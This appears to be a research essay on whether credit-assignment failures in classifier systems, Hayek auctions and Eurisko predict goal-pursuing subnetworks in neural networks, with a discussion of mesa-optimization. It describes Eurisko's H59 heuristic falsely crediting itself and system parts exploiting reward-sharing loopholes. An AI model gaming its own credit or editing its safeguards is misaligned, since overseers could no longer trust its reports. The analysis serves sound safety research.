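# Do the failures of bidding-agent learning systems predict goal-pursuing subnetworks in neural networks?

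## Two ways of training a system with many parts, and the inference from one to the other

A bidding-agent learning system is a program that learns by trial and error and consists of many small rules or programs, which bid for the right to act and pay one another in an internal currency. Researchers built most of these systems between the 1970s and about 2000. In some of them, parts accumulated currency while doing nothing useful for the system, or while harming it. An artificial neural network also has many parts, which are simple units joined by adjustable connections, but nearly everyone trains neural networks by gradient descent, which involves no bids or money. Do the failures of the older systems give any reason to expect gradient descent to produce a part of a network that pursues a goal of its own?

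Both kinds of learner face the credit assignment problem. The essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* defines this as turning feedback on a strategy made of interacting pieces into improvements to that strategy. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of chess, where the decision just before checkmate is seldom the one to blame and the losing move may have come much earlier. If the only feedback is "lost", the learner needs a way to determine which of its many parts should change.

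### One cycle of a classifier system

John Holland, who also invented the genetic algorithm, proposed the classifier system in 1976. Holland and Judith Reitman ran the first implementation in 1978, on a maze with seven locations, and Holland's 1980 revision became the standard design (Bull 2014, *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*). Each rule in that design has a condition, an action and a strength, which is a number that stores the rule's credit.

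At the start of each cycle, the system writes a description of its surroundings, a string of zeros and ones, on a shared message list and compares every rule's condition with the list. Conditions may contain wildcards, so 1#1 matches both 101 and 111. Every rule that matches makes a bid. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, sets the bid at a small constant, such as 1/8, times the rule's strength times its specificity, which is higher the fewer wildcards the condition contains. He reasoned that a rule that needs more information before it fires is more likely to be relevant to the current situation. The highest bidders win, or in some versions a lottery weighted by the bids picks the winners. The winners post their own messages for the next cycle, and certain messages cause an action in the world, such as moving a robot one step.

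Then the winners pay. Each winner's bid goes to the rules whose messages, one step earlier, satisfied its condition, in equal shares. If the environment hands out a reward, the rules active at that moment divide it. (Bull notes that versions differed here, and that in some only the rule that produced the system's output got the reward.) For a rule *i* that acts at time *t*, the bucket brigade therefore changes strength like this:

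$$S_i(t+1) = S_i(t) - B_i(t) + P_i(t) + R_i(t)$$

$B_i$ is the rule's bid, $P_i$ is the total payment it receives from the rules that respond to its message on the next step, and $R_i$ is its share of any reward. Holland compared each rule to a middleman, who stays in business only if customers pay at least as much as suppliers charge.

Suppose each rule bids a tenth of its strength, rule A has strength 100, and rule B, which always follows A, has strength 500. A pays 10, receives 50 and ends up at 140. Next time it pays 14, receives 50 and ends up at 176. If B's strength stays at 500, A's gradually rises towards 500. Grefenstette proved more generally that all the rules in a chain have equal strength at equilibrium. He also pointed out that a rule's strength under the bucket brigade predicts the next *internal* payment it will get, and predicts external reward only indirectly, through the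 rules further down the chain. When a rule belongs to several chains, the internal payment and the external reward can differ.

From time to time, a genetic algorithm creates new rules. It picks two parents, favouring strong rules, cuts their strings at the same point, swaps the tails, mutates a few characters and replaces weak rules with the offspring. So a rule's strength affects both how often it acts and how many descendants it leaves.

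Holland liked that none of this needs any memory of long sequences, since every transaction is between neighbours. But it is slow, because credit moves back only one link each time the whole sequence repeats. A rule that sets up the reward *n* steps ahead waits roughly *n* repetitions for its first share, unless some rule stays active throughout and links it to the reward.

Eric Baum designed the Hayek machine in the 1990s, and Baum and Durdanovic (2000) extended it in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*. Only one program at a time owns the world. It buys sole control at auction, acts, keeps any reward and sells control to the next buyer. Baum meant this design to close loopholes in Holland's scheme, as Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber call them in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, that let a rule profit from actions that did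 not help the system.

Researchers still use this idea. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents bid for the right to take the next step on a problem, with each winner paying the previous one. On a standard set of mathematics problems, a population of deliberately restricted agents improved from 15.9% correct to 57.0% in its best run. The average across runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single unrestricted agent using the same underlying model.

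### Gradient descent in a small network

Consider a network that estimates the price of a house from its floor area and its age. Two hidden units each take a weighted sum of the two inputs and pass it through a simple curve, and an output unit takes a weighted sum of their results. That makes six weights (real networks add some constants). Training begins with random weights. The training program feeds in a house whose price it has on record, compares the network's estimate with that price, and computes a loss $L$, say half the squared difference. It then changes every weight $w$ by the same formula:

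$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The derivative $\partial L/\partial w$ is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight alone changes, and $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small positive number. If raising a weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by about 0.002, the derivative is about 2, and with a learning rate of 0.01 the weight goes down by 0.02. The backpropagation algorithm computes all six derivatives in a single pass backwards through the network, and it does the same for the billions of weights in a large language model.

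In gradient descent, weights don't have to compete to take part, and the procedure doesn't copy or delete them. In its plain form, it uses each derivative for one step and then discards it, whereas a rule in a classifier system keeps a strength value for as long as the rule exists.

On paper, though, the two updates look more alike than the vocabulary suggests. Grefenstette analysed a simpler cousin of the bucket brigade, the profit-sharing plan, which waits until the external reward $p$ arrives and then collects a bid $bS$ from every rule that took part and pays each of them $bp$. The new strength is $S - bS + bp$, or

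$$S + b\,(p - S)$$

He pointed out the resemblance to the Widrow-Hoff rule, an early method for training artificial neurons. The formula above is a gradient step with learning rate $b$ on the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(p-S)^2$, whose derivative with respect to $S$ is $-(p-S)$. The bucket brigade replaces $p$ with the strength of the next rule.

The two methods therefore differ in which error they reduce, not in the form of their arithmetic. Training adjusts a rule's strength to reduce the error in a forecast of that rule's own income, whereas it adjusts a network's weight to reduce the whole network's loss. A rule's strength can forecast the rule's income perfectly even when the rule is worthless to the system, as long as the income continues.

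### The inference

With both procedures on the table, the argument from the old systems to neural networks runs roughly as follows.

1. Classifier systems gave each part its own credit, and kept, copied or removed the part according to that credit.
2. Some parts gained credit without improving the results of the whole, and persisted.
3. Gradient descent also computes a credit signal for each part of a neural network, and changes the part according to that signal.
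4. So gradient descent may breed parts that persist without helping the whole, and perhaps parts with ends of their own.

The payment rule let some rules prosper without contributing, although Holland thought it would prevent this. In his example, a rule C earns a reward when the environment is in the right state, a rule C₀ brings that state about, and a parasite C₁ posts a message that C responds to, without changing the environment. C₁ pays its bid every time it acts, but it often gets nothing back because the environment isn't ready and C fails to follow. C₁ therefore loses strength until it can no longer compete.

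Holland then mentioned, in a parenthesis, a "more interesting case" where C₀ and C₁ act at the same moment, but he did not pursue it. The case is interesting because the two rules split C's bid equally. If C bids 50 and both rules posted matching messages, each collects 25, though C₁ did nothing to earn it. Provided C₁ seldom acts without C₀, it profits whenever its own bid is below 25. Baum and Durdanovic saw the same fault in the sharing of external reward. When many rules are active at once, any of them can profit by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action worsens the system's performance.

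The worry still applies, at least in part, to newer designs. In their theoretical appendix, Qi and colleagues argue that bankruptcy removes a lone agent that bids more than it earns, but that payments among colluding agents cancel out, so the cartel survives or fails as a whole. A cartel that at least breaks even in its dealings with outsiders may persist, or even become a monopoly.

The claim that credit shapes parts of networks is also fairly safe, and people working on these systems have themselves linked the two families. QuantEcon's *Genetic Algorithms and Classifier Systems*, a lecture for economists, presents the simplest neural network and the classifier system as alternative "brains" for simulated agents. In 1989 Jürgen Schmidhuber built a hybrid, the neural bucket brigade, in which the money is the substance of the network's weights, as Kwee and colleagues describe it. *Market-based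 Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) tries to make an existing analogy between markets and backpropagation precise.

The weak point is the step to the last line, which depends on the unstated premise that parasites came from assigning credit part by part, and not from something peculiar to how the bucket brigade did it. *The Credit Assignment Problem* can be used to argue for or against this premise. It describes backpropagation as essentially the correct version of what the bucket brigade was meant to do, which was to pass credit back along chains. If that is right, the parasites may have come from a flaw in the bucket brigade, and a method without that flaw needn't have them. But the essay later cites the bucket brigade as a warning that credit assignment systems easily let in parasites that destroy learning, and it applies this warning well beyond classifier systems.

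LS-1, a rival to Holland's system that Stephen Smith built around 1980, applied the genetic algorithm to complete lists of rules and scored each list by how well it did at the task as a whole. It learned mazes and played decent poker. Individual rules had no income, so they could not take it from one another. A useless rule could presumably still survive by being in a good list, since, as Grefenstette observes, LS-1 had no direct way to learn what an individual rule was worth. Gradient descent combines features of both designs. It adjusts each part separately, as Holland's system did, but bases the adjustments on the score of the whole, which is also what LS-1 used. How much of the trouble with Holland's system carries over to gradient descent depends on whether it came from adjusting parts separately or from not basing those adjustments on the score of the whole.

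It also depends on what one means by trouble. "Parasite" is an evocative word, and it makes it easy to slide between three claims of increasing strength:

- **(a) Useless or harmful parts persist.** One tests this by removing a part and checking whether the loss stays the same or falls. Finding such parts in a network would be unsurprising. If a small change to a weight makes no difference to the loss, its derivative is zero, and plain gradient descent leaves it exactly where it is.
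- **(b) They persist because of their own effect on how credit is given.** This is internal rent-seeking, and C₁ is a clean example: change the rule for splitting payments, leave the task alone, and its living disappears. In a network the claim needs careful handling, because every unit's activity enters into the derivatives of the weights around it. Influence over one's own credit is therefore everywhere. The claim is that such influence explains why a part survives when its contribution to the loss does not.
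- **(c) They pursue goals.** The part represents some outcome and steers towards it across varied situations, and the outcome differs from what the whole network is trained for.

C₁ falls well short of (c). It consists of two fixed strings and a number, with no representation of its own strength or of anything else it could be said to seek, and it gains strength only because of the arithmetic. The agents in Qi and colleagues' economy are more capable, since a language model can represent an outcome and plan for it, but that capacity came from the underlying frozen model, and the auction selected among agents that already had it. Evidence for the weaker claims is therefore not evidence for (c) without a reason to think that a part that benefits from misdirected credit would become one that plans to get it.

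### A part with a goal, or a whole model with one

A second mistake would be to assume that a system trained for a goal must itself pursue that goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which made the idea of optimizers produced by training familiar in AI safety, distinguishes being optimized *for* something from optimizing for it. For example, training tunes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier itself generally isn't searching for anything. If training does produce a network that runs its own search, there are two optimizers, which the paper calls the base optimizer (the learning algorithm) and the mesa-optimizer (the neural network).

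The mesa-optimizer is the entire trained model. People have also called it an "inner optimizer", a looser phrase that regularly led readers to picture several small agents forming inside one network. That is a different hypothesis and involves a different mechanism.

A network trained to win at chess might, as a whole, have learned to play for captured pieces, because capturing them nearly always went along with winning in the training games. Every part of the network would then serve the same slightly wrong goal. This can happen without any part outcompeting another, so the parasites of classifier systems are little evidence about it. Alternatively, most of the network might play to win while one cluster of units biases the play towards positions that suit some aim of the cluster's own. That cluster would be a goal-pursuing subnetwork, and it faces an extra obstacle because, wherever the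 bias loses games, the gradient for the cluster's weights works against it. In a classifier system, the whole chess network corresponds to the full population of rules, and the cluster corresponds to a single rule or a gang of them.

In an intermediate case, the chess network might contain a module that looks several moves ahead and passes the best line to the rest. Some readers of the 2019 paper argued that a trained model may contain an optimizer without being one. Such a module does search, but for what the whole network is trained to achieve. Finding one would show that gradient descent can build optimization into a part of a network, but not whether any part works against the rest.

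## What went wrong in classifier systems: experiments and case reports

### Getting paid for being there

Some arithmetic shows how serious the fault that Baum and Durdanovic saw in shared rewards can be.

Suppose a useful rule bids a tenth of its strength each time it acts, and then receives a reward of 100. At strength 500 it loses its bid of 50, gains 100 and ends up at 550. At strength 900 it loses 90 and ends up at 910. Its strength stops growing at 1,000, where the bid equals the reward. Now suppose an idle rule matches in the same situations, though its message changes nothing. The two rules split the reward and receive 50 each. The useful rule loses strength and the idle rule gains it until both settle at 500, where each bids 50.

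More generally, if $n$ rules split a total reward $R$ and each bids a fraction $b$ of its strength, each of them settles at

$$S^* = \frac{R}{b\,n}$$

A rule's action enters this formula only through its effect on the total reward. Suppose the intruder's message interferes with the useful action enough to cut the reward from 100 to 80. Each rule now receives 40, and its strength settles at 400. Removing the intruder would restore the reward to 100, and removing the useful rule would reduce it to zero, yet the two rules have the same strength. Holland's argument that parasites go broke doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the parasite sometimes acts when no payment follows.

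With ten idle intruders, eleven rules receive about 9 each and settle at a strength of about 91. A mediocre rule elsewhere that receives an unshared 20 settles at 200, so the genetic algorithm will favor it as a parent over the rule that brings in the 100. If the system then deletes the useful rule, the intruders lose a tenth of their strength each time they act and fall to half within about seven rounds, but this decline comes too late to save the useful rule.

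These figures are for a system in which all the rules act every time. In real systems rules competed to act, and some designers also taxed strength, so a parasite's income could be quite different. But neither competition nor taxes make a rule's income depend on its contribution.

### A losing move with a high strength

A harmful rule can gain high strength even when only one rule acts at a time, so that no rule can share in another's reward. This happened in a system that Grefenstette tested on a very small problem.

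He suggested picturing the problem as the end of a game of Othello. Each episode starts in one of two positions, chosen at random, and lasts three moves. From position A, the rules R1, R3 and R6 lead to a big win worth 1,000. From position B, R2 leads to a choice between R5 and R4. R5 leads to R7 and a narrow win worth 300. R4 leads to a position where R6 applies again, but this time R6 loses the game and earns nothing. So the best possible average is 650.

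Grefenstette turned off the genetic algorithm, gave every rule a strength of 100 and a bid of one tenth, and ran 1,000 episodes with the bucket brigade and 1,000 with the profit-sharing plan, which credits rules directly from the reward at the end of the episode.

| Rule | Role | Strength, bucket brigade | Strength, profit-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | opens the winning line | 648 | 1,000 |
| R2 | leads to the fork | 567 | 299 |
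| R3 | continues the winning line | 645 | 1,000 |
| R4 | at the fork, leads to the loss | 644 | 4 |
| R5 | at the fork, leads to the narrow win | 300 | 300 |
| R6 | last move of both the big win and the loss | 531 | 999 |
| R7 | last move of the narrow win | 300 | 300 |

Under the bucket brigade, R4 ends up more than twice as strong as R5, although R5 wins and R4 loses. This happens because R6 receives large rewards in games that began at A and, in either position, passes a tenth of its strength to whichever rule acted just before it. R4 therefore gains strength from rewards it did not help produce. At these strengths, the lottery at the fork picks R4 about two times in three. The system averaged 526 per episode under the bucket brigade and 628 under profit-sharing.

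This small example passes both tests that conclusions (a) and (b) require. Deleting R4 would make every game from B end in the narrow win and raise the average to 650, so R4 is harmful. When Grefenstette changed the payment rule but not the game, R4's strength fell from 644 to 4, so its high strength came from the way the system assigned credit. He conjectured that the problem came from the bucket brigade itself, not from his simplified version of a classifier system.

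Profit-sharing isn't a general solution, though. It rewards every rule that acted during the episode by the same formula, so a rule that makes a pointless but harmless move on the way to a win would be rated as highly as the others.

Grefenstette also tried a larger problem with the genetic algorithm switched on. The problem had 288 states, eight decisions between start and finish, and final rewards ranging from 0 to 1,000. Moving at random earned 250 on average. Over five runs, a classifier system using the bucket brigade averaged 468, and one using profit-sharing averaged 632.

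He compared these with three systems that, like LS-1, bred whole lists of rules. The first gave individual rules no strengths and scored 724. The second used profit-sharing strengths to decide which of a list's matching rules should act, and scored 791. The third, RUDI, also used bucket-brigade strengths, but only to identify rules that tended to act in sequence, so that breeding would keep them together. It scored 943.

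This comparison bears on whether the trouble came from adjusting parts separately or from ignoring the score of the whole. Credit for individual rules helped once the score of the whole list decided what survived. The comparison is only suggestive, because the list-based systems each held 50 lists of 64 rules, while the classifier systems could hold only 128 rules in total. Grefenstette also warned that the classifier results depended on settings that nobody had much experience tuning.

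### Chains that collapse

In theory, the bucket brigade makes all the rules in a chain equally strong, but in practice it often didn't. In their 1989 review of the field, Wilson and Goldberg wrote that the early rules in a chain tend to stay weaker however often the sequence repeats. They gave two likely reasons. A sequence that starts further from the reward has more chances to go wrong before reaching it, and later rules collect payments more often because many different sequences lead into them.

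*Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS* (Cliff and Ross, 1995) quotes this passage and measures how bad the problem can get. ZCS is a classifier system that Stewart Wilson designed to be minimal in 1994, and it has no message list. Each rule that matches the current surroundings proposes an action. The system picks one action at random, weighted by the combined strength of the rules proposing it, and those rules split the payment. In the experiments, 400 rules steered a simulated animal across a grid of trees towards food, which earned a reward of 1,000.

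Cliff and Ross discovered the problem by accident. After they gave ZCS one or two bits of memory, well-trained populations of rules sometimes broke down without warning. They first suspected that the added memory had made learning unstable. But a poor move might also have displaced a better one after being rewarded by chance several times in a row. To rule out this kind of bad luck, they built a winding corridor of 18 cells with food at one end, where every cell looked different and had only one move that led towards the food. They expected ZCS without memory to learn this corridor easily, but it couldn't do so reliably.

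They then shortened the corridor and ran ZCS ten times at each length from 6 to 14 cells, for 10,000 trials per run. ZCS did well at 6 cells and had occasional spikes of bad performance at 9. Beyond 11 cells, its worst spells were worse than wandering at random. In one run with 13 cells, it found a nearly perfect set of rules, lost it, and then did worse than random for about 500 trials in a row.

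Part of the explanation is that rules for cells near the food crowd out rules for cells far from it. The animal starts each trial at a random cell, so in a 14-cell corridor it visits the cell next to the food 14 times as often as the cell at the far end. ZCS also reduces the reward at each step back along the chain, and Cliff and Ross calculate that the rules nearest the food receive about 85 times as much reward as the rules furthest away. ZCS breeds new rules from strong ones and deletes weak ones to make room, so rules for the far cells disappear. When no rule is left for a cell, ZCS creates one with a random action, which has a one in eight chance of being right.

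Crowding explains a sudden bad trial but not hundreds of them, since ZCS must have found a correct move for every cell by the time the trial ends. Cliff and Ross attribute the long collapses mainly to over-general rules, which match several situations that need different actions. For example, the second and seventh cells from the food differ in only two of their eight neighbouring squares. A rule that ignores those two squares matches in both cells, but the right move is south in the second and north in the seventh. If the rule's action is "south", it grows strong near the food and then overrules weaker, correct rules further away. It loses strength each time it fails there, but the decline can take many steps.

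To demonstrate the effect, they trained ZCS for 5,000 trials on a corridor of only four cells and then examined its rules in the full 18-cell version. It had never encountered the other 14 cells, so it should have had no rules for them. In eight of them, rules bred for the first four cells strongly favoured a wrong move. (In the last cell, one of these rules happened to favour the right move.)

Holland's bidding formula may make over-generality worse. Bids rise with specificity, so a precise rule outbids a vague one of equal strength. But a rule's strength settles where its bid equals its income. If two rules have the same income and one is half as specific, that rule must settle at twice the strength to make the same bid. A genetic algorithm that picks parents by strength will then favour the vaguer rule.

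It's a stretch to call all of this parasitism. The rules near the food are useful, and crowding occurs because the system keeps too many of them. An over-general rule helps in one place and does harm in another, so the effect of removing it depends on what else is in the population. Its strength comes from reward it helped to earn, whereas R4's came from another rule's success. Cliff and Ross's remedy was to make a rule's survival depend on the accuracy of its predictions, an approach Wilson was already developing.

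### Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic

The most striking case of a part manipulating its own credit comes from Eurisko, a program that had no bidding. Douglas Lenat conceived it in 1976 to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields ranging from set theory to chip design. Eurisko stored each heuristic as a record with named slots. The Worth slot held a rating of up to 1,000, and the MyCreator slot named the person or heuristic responsible for the record. Heuristics could modify other heuristics and had full access to the program's code.

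In *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the program, Lenat reports that one of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. He examined it with some excitement but at first couldn't see what made it so good. Closer monitoring showed that whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

The journalist George Johnson (1984) gives much the same account in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. In his version, the heuristic performed no useful function. It looked for the new concepts with the highest Worth and wrote its own name in their MyCreator slots. Johnson wrote that it had, in effect, learned how to cheat, while Lenat called it a bug.

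Eurisko as a whole was also good at finding loopholes. Lenat used it to design fleets for a war game called Traveller, and it won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no damage that mattered. That trick helped to win the game, as Lenat wanted, whereas H59 exploited the program's internal records and contributed nothing to its discoveries.

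Lenat found this kind of manipulation hard to prevent, because any safeguard he wrote would be code that the heuristics could change. He eventually put a small part of the program out of their reach. H59's success therefore depended on Eurisko both rating its parts individually and letting them edit the records behind the ratings. A classifier system also rates its rules individually, but it doesn't let them edit those ratings. A rule can affect its strength by acting at the right moment, but it can't write a new value for it.

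The case is thin evidence. Lenat gives it one paragraph, without a listing of H59 or any count of how often similar heuristics appeared. For decades outsiders couldn't check it, because Lenat shared little of the code and later said he had kept no copy. But in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame described finding the code in public archives in 2023. According to seveno4 in *EURISKO*, the page for a public copy of the code, it now runs on a version of the Lisp system it was written for, so someone could try to reproduce the result.

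### Did any of these parts have a goal?

R4 and H59 are good evidence that useless or harmful parts can persist (conclusion (a)), and that they can do so because of how they affect credit (conclusion (b)). This evidence alone doesn't show that such parts pursue goals (conclusion (c)).

R4 contains no description of a goal, although some of the old vocabulary seems to suggest that rules have goals. Grefenstette discusses a 1985 analysis by Westerdale, who described the bucket brigade as rewarding rules for reaching subgoals. A rule's subgoal in this sense is the set of states in which the next rule can act, so R4 is rewarded for reaching a state where R6 applies. That subgoal is part of Westerdale's description of the payment scheme, while R4 itself consists of a condition that matches the fork and a move to make there. If someone changed the board so that the same move led elsewhere, R4 would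 still make it.

These rules also had very little room for a goal. In Grefenstette's larger experiment, each rule consisted of eight characters and one of three moves, which allows 19,683 possible rules, or about 14 bits per rule. Cliff and Ross's version of ZCS with memory could carry one or two bits from one step to the next. The rules used these bits to track where the animal had come from when two places looked the same, which helped it reach the food.

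H59 comes closest to being an exception, because its action directly targeted the credit records. Readers of *Demons in Imperfect Search*, an essay about search processes that give rise to structures which exploit their weaknesses, argued over what the case shows. The commenter who brought up Eurisko bet that it would have stayed stuck on the name-writing trick even if Lenat had let it run forever. The essay's author replied that we should look for a selection process in which structures compete and the better exploiters win. Another commenter objected that even a self-reinforcing loop isn't necessarily an optimizer.

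That objection seems right in the case of H59. As Lenat describes it, the heuristic had one trigger and one response. He reports no evidence of a goal, such as H59 finding another way to raise its rating when he blocked the name-writing. He worried that heuristics had the access needed to change safeguards, but they could have made such a change by chance.

Another of Lenat's bugs shows that reading a goal into a heuristic's content can be misleading. Eurisko once produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. One of the first it eliminated was itself, whereas an agent trying to get rid of the others would have left itself until last.

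So none of these cases supports (c). The classifier systems are weak evidence about what larger parts might do, since a 14-bit rule could hardly have represented a goal and planned for it. Eurisko's heuristics were pieces of Lisp code and had more capacity to do this, but the one known to have exploited the credit system used a fixed trick.

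## Experiments that changed the rules of payment: Hayek machines and accuracy-based fitness

R4, the losing move in Grefenstette's small game, lost nearly all its strength when he changed the payment rule. That test is clean, but it covers only seven rules in one tiny problem. In the 1990s Eric Baum and Stewart Wilson each kept the idea of learning with many small competing parts, but changed what the parts earned or how their earnings were used. Baum tried to build an economy in which no program could profit at the system's expense. Wilson stopped using income to decide which rules to breed. Their work is the nearest thing to a controlled test of what causes parasitism, although neither of them changed just one thing.

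### How the Hayek auction works

In Baum and Durdanovic's version, every program tries its actions on a simulated copy of the current world and returns a number as its estimate of what the resulting state is worth. It bids that number or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder pays the current owner, carries out its actions on the actual world and collects any reward. Then the system holds another auction.

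Suppose a task takes three steps and pays 100 at the end. Program A opens with a bid of 60, and this money leaves the economy because there is no previous owner to pay. B buys the world from A for 75, and C buys it from B for 90 and earns the 100. A and B each make a profit of 15, and C makes 10.

Wealth also determines which programs reproduce and which are deleted. A program that has more than ten times a fixed starting sum creates a mutated copy of itself and gives the copy that sum from its own wealth. In return, it takes about a tenth of the copy's profits. If a program's wealth falls below its starting sum, the system deletes it and returns what is left to its creator, so a new program is deleted if it loses money on its first trade. Every program also pays a very small tax on the computing it uses.

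### Why a newcomer should have to help

Baum's design requires that everything of value has an owner, that trades are voluntary, and that trades neither create nor destroy money. The whole world is sold to one program at a time, and only that owner can act or collect a reward. Trades are voluntary because the owner can also bid in the next auction, and if it wins, it pays itself and keeps the world for free. Baum and Durdanovic blame the lack of such property rights for the problems of classifier systems and Eurisko, where the heuristic H59 could put its name on other heuristics' discoveries.

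With winning bids $b_1, \dots, b_m$ and a final reward $R$, the programs' profits from one episode add up to

$$(b_2 - b_1) + (b_3 - b_2) + \dots + (R - b_m) = R - b_1$$

Payments between programs cancel out, so, leaving the opening bid aside, a newcomer's profit can come only from a bigger reward or from another program's losses. Baum and Durdanovic assume that programs are rational, meaning that programs accept only profitable trades. Under that assumption no program keeps trading at a loss, so a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the world pays the whole system. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) states a narrower version, in which a new program can enter the market if and only if it has greater expected utility than its direct competitors.

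The intruder that cut a shared reward from 100 to 80 still ended up as strong as the useful rule beside it. In a Hayek machine, the two can't act at the same time. If the useful program bids 95, the intruder has to bid more than 95 to act in its place and then earns only 80, so it loses more than 15 each time. The intruder also loses if it acts first and then sells the world to the useful program, provided that program's bid reflects the damage, because the program then pays at most 80 for what the intruder bought for more than 95.

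This protection depends on incumbents bidding close to what the world is worth to them. If the useful program bids only 60, the intruder can bid 70, collect 80 and make a profit of 10 while costing the system 20. A Hayek program bids whatever its code returns, rather than raising its bid as a rational incumbent would, so the intruder is safe until a mutated copy of the useful program outbids it. Once a copy bids above 80, this kind of intruder can't profit.

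### Do irrational programs go broke?

Evolution starts with random code, which is far from rational. Baum and Durdanovic argue that other programs exploit the irrational ones, which then go broke, so only useful collaborators survive. Baum's 1998 paper *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* offers a theorem for rational agents, but only a conjecture, supported by two working implementations, that economies starting from non-rational agents will learn. This summary relies on the paper's abstract, as quoted in a 2007 blog post of the same title by a discussion group, Emergent Epistemology Salon.

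Qi and colleagues have since proved part of it for their economy of language-model agents. An agent goes bankrupt in finite time if it overbids by at least some fixed amount in every recurring situation where it can bid, as long as payoffs are bounded and their distribution stays the same. The second condition may not hold, because an agent's payoff includes the next winner's bid, which can change whenever another agent enters or leaves.

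The words "every recurring situation" matter even more. Baum and Durdanovic list the auctions in one solved puzzle from Rush Hour, a game about freeing a blocked car. The last program bid 13.853 for a reward of 13. It remained in the system because it made a profit on other puzzles.

A small overbid like that does little harm, but a larger one can let R4 win again. Suppose Grefenstette's rules were programs in a Hayek auction, each with one fixed bid. R6 earns 1,000 at the end of games that start from A and nothing at the end of games from B that go through R4. If both kinds of game are equally common, R6 earns 500 on average, so it can bid up to 500 every time and stay solvent. R4 can then sell to R6 for nearly 500, whereas R5 can get at most 300 for its position. So R4 outbids R5 at the fork, and every game from B earns nothing. The average reward is 500 instead of 650, even though money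 is conserved and every program covers its costs.

A competitor of R6 that bids only in games from A would fix this. It could afford to bid up to 1,000, so it would take over R6's profitable games and leave R6 with the losing ones. R6 would then go broke, R4 would lose its customer, and R5 would get the fork. The auction would reward this specialist well, but a mutation must first produce it, and the language the programs are written in must let them tell the two positions apart.

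A program that overpays also takes time to go broke. If it overpays by 1 and has 1,000 to spare, it can do so a thousand times. Until then, other programs can profit by steering the world into the states it overpays for, even if those states are useless. Qi and colleagues cite Baum's finding that rules which let bids adapt can produce speculative bubbles, where programs buy because they can resell at a higher price. Conserving money doesn't prevent a bubble, since the sellers' gains are the last holder's losses. In Qi and colleagues' own system, an agent's bid is fixed just above the highest competing bid when the agent first becomes eligible, and this worked better than the other schemes they tried.

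A run of bad luck can bankrupt even a useful program. Qi and colleagues therefore prove only that a program bidding below its expected payoff has some positive chance of surviving forever. The guaranteed chance rises with starting wealth. This makes bankruptcy a noisy test of usefulness, and it works best on programs that lose money wherever they act.

### Obeying the rules and breaking them

Baum and Durdanovic tested their economy mainly on Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. One stack is a fixed template. The learner must copy it onto a second stack by moving one block at a time among the other three stacks, then declare that it has finished. A correct copy of *n* blocks earns a reward of *n*, and anything else earns nothing.

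In the best run, Hayek solved almost 90% of problems with three-colour templates 200 blocks high, with hundreds of programs acting one after another before any reward arrived. This was a big improvement on classifier systems, which, as Baum and Durdanovic note, rarely kept chains of more than a few rules stable. The population of a thousand or more programs had divided into a few that cleared wrong blocks, a large majority that stacked blocks, and some that declared the task finished.

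Hayek achieved this result with a built-in function that its programs could call to count how many blocks were already correct. Without it, Hayek learned an approximation of the function and reached about 50 blocks. When given an added instruction that chose at random between two pieces of code, it discovered the exact function, but the resulting programs ran so slowly that it reached only 20 blocks in a week. Baum and Durdanovic also trained a neural network for comparison, which reached about 8 blocks with the counting function on an easier version of the task.

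They then broke their own rules:

| Change | Condition it breaks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the auction winner at random, with chances proportional to the bids | Voluntary trade | Never more than 6 blocks, even with the counting function, and no progress on Rubik's Cube |
| Give newcomers money from outside the system | Conservation of money | Programs exploited the free money and stopped cooperating on the task |
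| Tax computing more heavily than about 0.00001 per instruction | Conservation of money | The economy collapsed to essentially random programs |

The lottery could let parasites profit. Suppose a useful program bids 90 and ten idle ones bid 10 each. Some idle program wins more than half the time. It pays 10, does nothing, and sells the unchanged world to the next winner for about 48 on average. In the normal auction, it would have had to bid more than 90 to get the world.

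But the collapse could have a less interesting cause. Over long chains, a lottery does damage even if every program's credit is perfectly accurate. A system that picks the right program 99% of the time gets through 100 auctions without a wrong pick only 37% of the time. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because some wrong moves in Blocks World are easy to repair. The experiment shows that the selection rule matters a great deal. But Baum and Durdanovic don't report which programs grew rich in those runs, so it's unclear how much of the damage came from parasites and how much from bad luck in the draw.

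The experiments with free money are better evidence about credit, and they also fit the argument about irrational programs. Normally a newcomer's starting money comes from its parent, so a family that keeps producing overbidders pays for them. If the money comes from outside, the supply of overbidders never runs out, and other programs can earn money from them without solving anything. Baum and Durdanovic say that bugs in their code created money more than once and that the system immediately learned to exploit this, but they give no figures.

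The tax result is a different kind of failure. When the tax drains the economy too fast, useful programs run out of money along with useless ones. This shows that the economy needs enough money in circulation to support long chains, but it isn't evidence of parasitism.

Qi and colleagues' ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time, had much milder effects. On a set of financial research questions, their full system averaged 52.5% and the version without auctions 48.0%, a gap of less than one question on a 20-question test. When the system stopped creating new agents from failed ones, the average fell to 26.0%. On the mathematics problems, cutting rewards to a fifth lowered the average from 43.9% to 39.0%, and quadrupling them lowered it to 40.9%. One plausible reason for the difference from Hayek is that each of these agents was already a capable language model,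 so it had less to learn from the economy.

### A reimplementation that got stuck at five blocks

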